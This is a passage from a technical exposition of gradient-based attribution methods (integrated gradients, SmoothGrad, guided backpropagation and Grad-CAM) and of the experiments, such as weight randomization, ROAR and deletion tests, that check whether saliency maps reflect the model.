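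In the example, the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The output rises as $2\alpha$ until $\alpha = 0.5$ and then stays at 1. The gradient is $(1, 1)$ on the first half of the line and $(0, 0)$ on the second, so its average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and each feature receives an attribution of 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any standard network by the fundamental theorem of calculus. If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs too, completeness guarantees that the feature receives some credit. It also provides a check on the computation, which in practice replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually brought the total within 5%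 of the output difference, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

They also required implementation invariance, which means that two networks computing the same function always receive the same attributions. Integrated gradients meet this requirement because they use only derivatives of the function. DeepLIFT and at least one version of LRP do not, and the paper gives an example of two networks that agree on every input but receive different attributions from both methods.

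Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. When they examined the architecture, they found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds had to contribute equally. This example supports the method better than any heatmap, because the attributions led to a fact about the model that someone could confirm independently. In a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the attributions showed that an irrelevant word, the name "charles", counted towards "yes or no".

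Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the features. If the path from $(0, 0)$ raises $x_1$ to 1 first and $x_2$ afterwards, $x_1$ receives all the credit, and the total is still 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it gives equal credit to interchangeable features. Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which the features could be switched on, also do this but can give different answers. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while the average over orders gives each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

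The straight line also passes through inputs that may never occur. With a black baseline, it consists of darker and darker copies of the photograph, and the gradients at very dark copies count as much as those near the original. If the network behaves oddly on the very dark copies, that behaviour affects the explanation.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The running example gives a different attribution for each of three baselines, with the input fixed at $(1, 1)$:

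| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row correctly divides up the difference between $f(1,1)$ and the output at that row's baseline. In the last row that difference is zero, so the row is not evidence that the model ignores $x_2$.

A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. The black ball is therefore missing from an integrated-gradients map with a black baseline, just as it is from gradient times input. A white baseline would make the ball visible again but remove the background.

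Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that one can read the attributions as shares of the score. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal, a condition that a black image and an image of pure noise both meet. An image of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance might have a score of zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the attributions would reflect the disturbance as well as the photograph being explained.

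For other kinds of data, the choice of baseline depends on the intended comparison. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results on DNA sequences with two baselines: the average frequencies of the four bases, and shuffled copies of the sequence, with the attributions averaged over the copies. A shuffled copy has the same composition as the original, so it isolates the effect of base order. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list further options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, including the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred version of the picture. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline along with the heatmap.

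### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues addressed the noise instead. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla S(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Baehrens and colleagues had suggested a similar average over a small box, to limit the effect of mislabelled training points. In the newer paper, maps looked best when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 samples brought little visible improvement.

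SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, which is equivalent to taking the gradient of the average score over those copies. It therefore explains a smoothed version of the model. This is sensible if the jumps in the gradient are meaningless, but it assumes that the chosen noise level is right and that the network's behaviour on noisy images is informative about its behaviour on clean ones.

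Averaging corrects for saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input into the region where the output still changes. At $(1, 1)$ in the example, each averaged derivative equals the probability that noise pushes the sum of the features below 1. That probability is practically zero for $\sigma = 0.1$, about 0.08 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 0.24 for $\sigma = 1$. The explanation of the same input therefore depends on $\sigma$, which the model doesn't determine.

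Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights lay on the object and not on the background. They are open about the lack of any known right answer to compare with. Coherence has the same weakness as the localization test, since an accurate map of a classifier that relies on the background would fail. (The experiments in the next section use other measures.)

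### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two further methods change the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a "deconvolutional network", which runs a classifier's layers in reverse to project an activation onto the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this computation is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) combined the ReLU rules of backpropagation and the deconvolutional network into guided backpropagation.

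Let $u$ be a unit's sum in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches its ReLU in the backward pass. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules in a form equivalent to this:

| Method | The ReLU passes $R$ back if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $u > 0$ |
| Deconvolution | $R > 0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $u > 0$ and $R > 0$ |

The deconvolution rule discards negative signals on the reasoning that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either. This also removes much of the clutter, and the resulting pictures are often very sharp. But they are no longer derivatives of the score or, in general, of any other function. *Striving for Simplicity* calls the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

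The loss can also affect features that count in favor of the class. In the network from the first section, $S = 3 - 3h_1 + h_2$ with $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(1-x_1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, the gradient at $(0.5, 0.5)$ is $(3, 1)$. The signal arriving at $h_1$ is −3, so both of the altered rules discard it and return $(0, 1)$. They erase $x_1$, which raises the score three times as fast as $x_2$, because it acts by reducing the activity of a unit that lowers the score. The rules also don't fix saturation. In the network that Shrikumar and colleagues use for $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$, the only hidden unit has a negative effect on the output, so both rules return zero everywhere, even at inputs where the output isn't saturated.

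Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but tended to fail on pictures with a uniform background. It also seemed the weakest at producing different maps for two classes in the same picture, such as a cat and a dog. A map that hardly depends on the class can't explain why the model chose one class over another.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) avoids most of the noise by stopping the backward pass early. It differentiates the class score with respect to the activations of the last convolutional layer, whose channels each form a coarse grid over the picture. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$ and the grid has $Z$ positions, then

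$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The first step averages each channel's derivatives to get its weight for the class. The second adds up the channels using these weights and sets negative values to zero. Enlarging the resulting grid to the size of the photograph gives the map. A 14 by 14 grid on a picture 224 pixels wide gives blocks 16 pixels wide, so the map can locate a dog but not its whiskers.

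Grad-CAM reduces the speckle because the gradient passes through fewer ReLUs and averaging over positions cancels many of the remaining fluctuations. But the averaging also gives a weight of zero to a channel that supports the class in the top half of the picture and counts equally against it in the bottom half, so that channel drops out of the map. Grad-CAM also treats each grid position as representing the patch of picture underneath it, although units in a late layer usually receive input from a much larger area. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains the usual choice of the last convolutional layer as the best expected compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. The weights can still vanish if the layers above the chosen one are saturated.

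Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map to recover fine detail. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it therefore misses negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

### Gradients inside language models

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for each possible next token. Tokens can't vary by small amounts, but the model first converts each one into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the score has a derivative with respect to each of those numbers. Token attribution multiplies each derivative by the difference between the embedding and a baseline embedding, then adds up the products for each token. Integrated gradients uses the average of each derivative along the line between the baseline and the actual embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to a translation system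 in 2017, and it attributed the German "Morgen" mostly to the English "morning". Their baseline was a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word. They justified this choice on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

The same calculation works for activations inside the model. If $a_i$ is the activation of an internal feature and $y$ is an output of interest, then

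$$y(a_i \to 0) - y \approx -a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

Gradient times activation therefore estimates the effect of switching the feature off (ablation). One backward pass gives this estimate for every feature, whereas real ablations require a separate run of the model for each. A variant called attribution patching replaces $-a_i$ with the difference between $a_i$ and its value for another text. Both estimates are linear, so they fail in the same way as the gradient in the first example. Two features that back each other up can both appear irrelevant.

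In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such attributions with the effects of real interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents one layer's activations as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained two small classifiers, or probes, on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and computed attributions for the probes' outputs. They then raised 116 features one at a time inside the language model and recorded how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

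For the nonlinear probe, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the size of its measured effect was 0.20 for gradient times activation and 0.28 for integrated gradients. Only the correlation for integrated gradients remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither method predicted the *direction* of the effect, with correlations of −0.03 and −0.05. The attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between two methods is poor evidence that either is right.

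The plain weights of the linear probe did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. This makes sense because raising a feature by a set amount should change the output by that amount times the derivative, which in a linear probe is the weight. Multiplying the weight by the activation instead predicts the effect of removing the feature. Averaging attributions over 2,000 sentences may also have made their signs unreliable, because activations above and below the baseline largely cancel. But in a fairer comparison, which set attributions for individual sentences against real ablations of the features active in them, the linear probe's correlations were still only 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction.

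These figures don't isolate the error of the linear estimate, because the attributions are for a probe's output, while the effects of the ablations were measured on the language model's own scores. The model may not use the features that the probe relies on. A more direct test would take the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful", and compare the resulting attributions with the same ablations.

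## Experiments on whether saliency maps reflect the model

A saliency map can highlight the object named in the prediction without depending on the model at all, yet people usually judge maps by whether they highlight that object. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for three photographs with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. The edge detector's output closely resembled some of the maps. A viewer who knows that the prediction was "bird" and sees the outline of a bird can easily assume that the outline shows why the model made that prediction.

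They also applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to predict children's ages from bone X-rays, then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor might have found either one convincing, even though the network with random weights had learned nothing.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

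Adebayo and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. If a map reflects what a model has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and two kinds of smaller network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They replaced the weights with random numbers in stages, from the output layer down towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each stage. Inception v3 took 17 stages. Randomizing single layers while leaving the rest trained gave similar results.

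They compared maps mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it once with signed values and once with absolute values. For the photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however much of the network was random. The plain gradient therefore did better than these two methods, even though its maps are speckled and often look unhelpful, while theirs look much cleaner.

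Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. On the photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape remained visible after many layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Multiplication by the input explains the difference. For example, a white digit might cover 20% of the pixels in an image whose black background is coded as 0. Multiplying this image by two unrelated lists of random numbers, which stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks, gives two products that are zero on the same 80% of the pixels. Their absolute values therefore have a rank correlation of about 0.98, but with the signs kept, the correlation is zero on average. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar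 experiment with random vectors and also found that the structure of the input dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero.

In their other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorized its training pictures and does no better than guessing on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test pictures. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The digit also remained clearly visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, although many values had changed sign. An analyst looking at these maps could have concluded that the network worked.

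Even an honest gradient can look like an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one 3×3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The derivative depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat, and at an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up. The filter can be random. They suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks.

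### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already shown mathematically why guided backpropagation hardly depends on the prediction. They analysed a network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a linear layer that produces the class scores. Let $y$ be one patch of the picture, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $v_i$ the weight that connects this filter's output at this patch to the class score. The patch's contribution to the map is proportional to

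$$\sum_i h(v_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot y > 0\,]$$

where $h(v) = v$ for the plain gradient and $h(v) = \max(0, v)$ for guided backpropagation.

The last factor keeps only the filters that respond to the patch, those whose weights point in roughly the same direction as $y$. If the filters are random, their components in other directions cancel on average, so the average of the remaining filters points along $y$ and looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation multiplies the filters by numbers that are never negative, so their sum still looks like the patch, and the sums for all the patches together reproduce the picture. The plain gradient multiplies the filters by positive and negative numbers in equal measure, so their contributions cancel and leave noise. The class affects the result only through the $v_i$, and once guided backpropagation has discarded the negative ones, the average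 of the rest is the same for every class.

The cancellation requires many filters relative to the patch size. For 3×3 filters on a colour picture, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for a close copy. The small patches of convolutional networks are therefore essential. In an experiment with small pictures, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Deconvolution gave only noise in the simplest network, but it also recovered the picture when the network included max-pooling, a layer that passes on the largest value in each neighbourhood.

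The theory is less rigorous for trained weights, which are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that the trained convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and that guided backpropagation reproduces the rest. This filtering depends on the training but hardly on the class. To check this, they used VGG-16, a standard image network, to draw maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

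The low distances are good evidence that guided backpropagation ignores the class. The high distances are weaker evidence that the gradient map is informative about the class, because any change in the score will greatly change a noisy gradient, whether or not the difference is meaningful.

### Two replies to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but object to the pictures Adebayo's group used to test this. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of an untrained network may do the same because there is nothing else to respond to. When the two maps agree for this reason, their agreement is not evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which usually have one object in the middle, may have the same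 problem to a lesser degree. In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder because it affects both the trained model and the pictures.

To remove it, they designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network *should* have different maps. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST picture, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, which is possible only by using the right object. In another, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

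On both tasks, the example maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label. The maps from random networks looked different and, for the photograph pairs, covered both objects. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient over guided backpropagation. It also follows that such a test is easy to pass, since both methods can pass it on a suitable task.

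Their evidence is a selection of pictures rather than a measured success rate, so it shows only that guided backpropagation *can* depend on the training. This is compatible with the theory of image recovery, because a network trained to name shapes may learn filters that don't respond to digits, and a method that redraws whatever passes the filters would then leave the digits out. Such a method could therefore highlight the right object for a task and still not depend on the class.

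In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. They ran the weight randomization test on three ImageNet networks, and also measured how far the prediction fell when they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of a photograph with a blurred copy. On average over 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient under randomization, as before. But it and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation were clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding patches that affected the prediction.

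Part of the explanation is noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A "method" that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore pass with nearly perfect marks. Rank correlation has the same weakness, as the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues confirms: the correlation between gradient maps and random maps was practically zero. Since gradients in ReLU networks can behave much like noise, some of the plain gradient's good performance may come from its noisiness.

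The other part is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues prove that if two equally large groups of units feed into the same unit through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In residual networks, the connections that skip layers also carry information around the randomized part. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after were still clearly correlated, so the map should have stayed similar too.

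Binder and colleagues still think that changing the weights ought to affect an explanation. They recommend using the randomization test only to detect whether there is any effect, and advise against ranking methods by the size of the change. On this view, it is still a problem for anyone debugging a network with guided backpropagation that its maps on ImageNet barely change when the weights are randomized, but the plain gradient's large change does not count in its favour. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image network and reported that the maps changed considerably.

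### Removing pixels and retraining

Binder's patch test is one of several tests that alter the picture instead of the model. In a *deletion* test, the experimenter removes parts of the picture in order of their rank on the map and records how quickly the class probability falls. In an *insertion* test, the experimenter starts with an empty picture, restores the highest-ranked parts first, and records how quickly the probability rises. The usual summary is the area under the probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

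In both tests, the probability may fall because a photograph full of grey squares resembles nothing in the training data, rather than because the photograph has lost anything important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such pictures.

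Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore retrains the network after each removal:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measure their test accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the map is supposed to be.

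They used ResNet-50, a residual network, and three sets of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels and trained the network five times on each altered data set, which took a lot of computation. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal on every data set and at every removal level. They also did no better than the edge detector. The three methods hardly differed from one another. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracy gap between the best and the worst was 3.62 percentage points on ImageNet and at most 5.17 on the other data sets. SmoothGrad did no better than random removal, and for plain and integrated gradients it did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better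 than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The same three basic methods had appeared to work without retraining but failed with it, so conclusions about them depend heavily on whether ROAR is a valid test.

One reason for doubt is the treatment of signs. Hooker and colleagues report that squaring the basic maps, with no averaging, raised all three slightly above random. Because squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values, the improvement suggests that the unsquared rankings used the signs and put pixels with large negative derivatives last. Simonyan's saliency map takes absolute values, so the squared version is the fairer test of it, and that version did barely better than random rather than worse.

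*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map traces the outline of a dog, blanking the highest-ranked pixels leaves a grey outline from which the retrained network can learn to recognise dogs. Random removal leaves no such outline, so a map could score worse than random *because* it marks the object.

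Smooth maps seem to have an advantage as well. A missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels destroys little information, while removing a solid area destroys a lot. Hooker and colleagues observed that their two successful variants removed whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Networks kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were removed, while Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did very well. The paper's own method scored slightly lower than Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a 2026 workshop version) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a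 later test that fills in the removed pixels more naturally. This bias may also partly explain Grad-CAM's success on the same photographs in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019).

A more basic objection is that ROAR does not measure the network being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that retrained networks are better evidence of which features matter in the data set than of which features the original network uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but maintain that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

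In their own demonstration on artificial data, they generated cases with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They ranked the other 12 as most important, the worst possible ranking. With retraining, accuracy fell only after those 12 were gone and they began removing the informative four. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they consider misleading. But all 16 features share a noise term, so a model fitted to them will generally use the 12 uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. Such a model does depend on all 16, so removing some of them should lower its accuracy. ROAR is the right test for finding which features carry information, while the deletion test without retraining comes closer to showing what this particular model uses.

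### What reverses the ranking in recent evaluations

Researchers have no agreed test of attribution methods, so they have no agreed ranking of them. The methods often order the features differently for the same prediction, and when two orders differ, at most one can be right. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

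A study of breast MRI scans shows how the assessment of a saliency map depends on the test used. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a classifier to sort scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and evaluated seven kinds of saliency map on 116 test scans. The classifier was a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and uses weights called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. Some of the maps use the attention weights alone, and others combine them with gradients or adapt Grad-CAM to the patches. The study didn't include the plain input gradient, so its results are more relevant to the tests than to the simplest saliency map.

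The group removed patches in four ways. They made them black or white, using values outside the range of any test scan, or set them to the lowest intensity in the scan, or excluded them from the network's attention so that they had no effect on the computation. The areas under the deletion curve for three of the methods and a random order were as follows, with lower values better:

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
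|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Excluded from attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map was only 0.009 better than a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the derivatives, was slightly worse than random. With the patches excluded from attention, HiResCAM was 0.095 better than random and the two best methods were 0.176 better. Black patches probably disrupt the network's prediction so much that the probability falls sharply whichever patches are blacked out first. A researcher who used only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps reflected the model well.

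The ranking of the two leading methods also depended on the replacement used for removed patches and on the part of the curve measured. When patches were excluded from attention, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole deletion curve, but Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of removals, with 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117. Grad-CAM led on insertion, with 0.637 to Rollout's 0.621. These differences are small, and the confidence intervals overlap in every case, so the study gives little reason to believe that either method is better.

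The effect of class was much larger. Maps based on attention alone are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues considered it unfair to compare them with maps drawn for one class. They made class-independent versions of the other maps by averaging over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM then fell from joint first to last among all the class-independent methods, with its deletion score worsening from 0.336 to 0.475. A map based on the last layer's attention, which had looked inferior to Grad-CAM, now beat it with 0.407. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage evidently came from class information. Averaging also changes the method, though, so the comparison is a fairer test of what class information contributes than of Grad-CAM as people use it.

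The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate the results, because a map should be faithful even to a poor model, but stronger classifiers might rank the methods differently. One can also tell little from looking at the maps. On a malignant scan, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, although their scores across the test set differed substantially.

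A test becomes harder to interpret once researchers design methods to do well on it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that methods that don't use gradients now get the best insertion and deletion scores. These methods divide a picture into regions, try many combinations, and keep those that best preserve the model's answer. Their good insertion scores are unsurprising, because the search maximizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The search can also find combinations that work because the masked picture happens to trigger the model, which may not have relied on those regions in the full picture.

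Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes report an object that isn't there. Gu and colleagues corrected 94.44% of such answers from one model and 96.00% from another by masking a small set of regions found by the search. These regions therefore affect the wrong answers, but comparisons with other masks of the same size are needed to show how specific the effect is.

### Planted features and unsuspected shortcuts

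A researcher can avoid much of the argument over removal by making data in which the relevant parts of each picture are known in advance, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their added shapes. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests the plain gradient this way. Each picture in its BlockMNIST data set consists of two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, which determines the label. The other contains a pattern that is the same in every picture, so it can't help to tell the classes apart.

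The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both the digit and the irrelevant block. The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial changes (small alterations designed to cause mistakes) mostly highlighted the digit. When the researchers always put the digit in the same position, the gradients of ordinary networks no longer highlighted the block. They conclude that the gradient for one picture can mark places where the useful feature appears in *other* pictures.

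They found a similar contrast on ordinary image data with a variant of ROAR. They retrained networks on images that kept either only a map's highest-ranked pixels or only its lowest-ranked pixels, rather than comparing the map with random removal. The highest-ranked pixels were often no more useful than the lowest-ranked ones for ordinary networks, but they were more useful for adversarially trained networks. This variant still relies on retraining, so the same objections apply to it. The BlockMNIST experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on retraining.

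The result conflicts with the espresso and baboon pictures, where the plain gradient of an ordinary network highlighted only the relevant photograph even though the positions were random. The two experiments used different networks and data, and Yona and Greenfeld showed examples without measuring how often the method succeeded. At the least, finding the planted object in one data set doesn't show that a gradient map will find it in another.

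People often want a saliency map to reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray that happens to correlate with a diagnosis. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artefacts in the training pictures and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would alert a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations included saliency maps and other attributions, as well as methods based on human-defined concepts and on influential training examples.

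None of the three kinds was effective when the user did not already know about the artefact, and the results were especially poor for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. A heatmap cannot show a blur well because the blur covers a whole area, and the map looks the same whether the model responds to the blur or to whatever the area contains. The task is much easier if the user knows about the artefact in advance and can compare maps for pictures with and without it, but the user then already suspects the problem that the map was supposed to reveal.

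Attribution methods also gave false alarms, indicating that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. It is therefore worth removing a tag and running the model again whether or not the map highlights the tag.

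## Why models with the same predictions can have different gradients

In the BlockMNIST experiment, ordinary and adversarially trained networks learned the same task, but their gradients highlighted different parts of the images. Gradients can differ even between models whose predictions agree exactly, because class scores contain a part that has no effect on the probabilities and because the training data cover only a small part of the possible inputs.

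### Adding the same function to every logit

Because the softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x)$$

The gradient of each score, however, changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own.

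For example, let a two-class model have the logits $(2x_1, 0)$, and let $g = 5x_2$. Adding $g$ to both logits gives $(2x_1 + 5x_2,\; 5x_2)$, and the gradient of the first logit changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 5)$. A saliency map of the new logit ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, although $x_2$ has no effect on either probability. Integrated gradients of the logit have the same problem. At $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, they assign 2 to $x_1$ and 5 to $x_2$, which correctly adds up to the new logit of 7.

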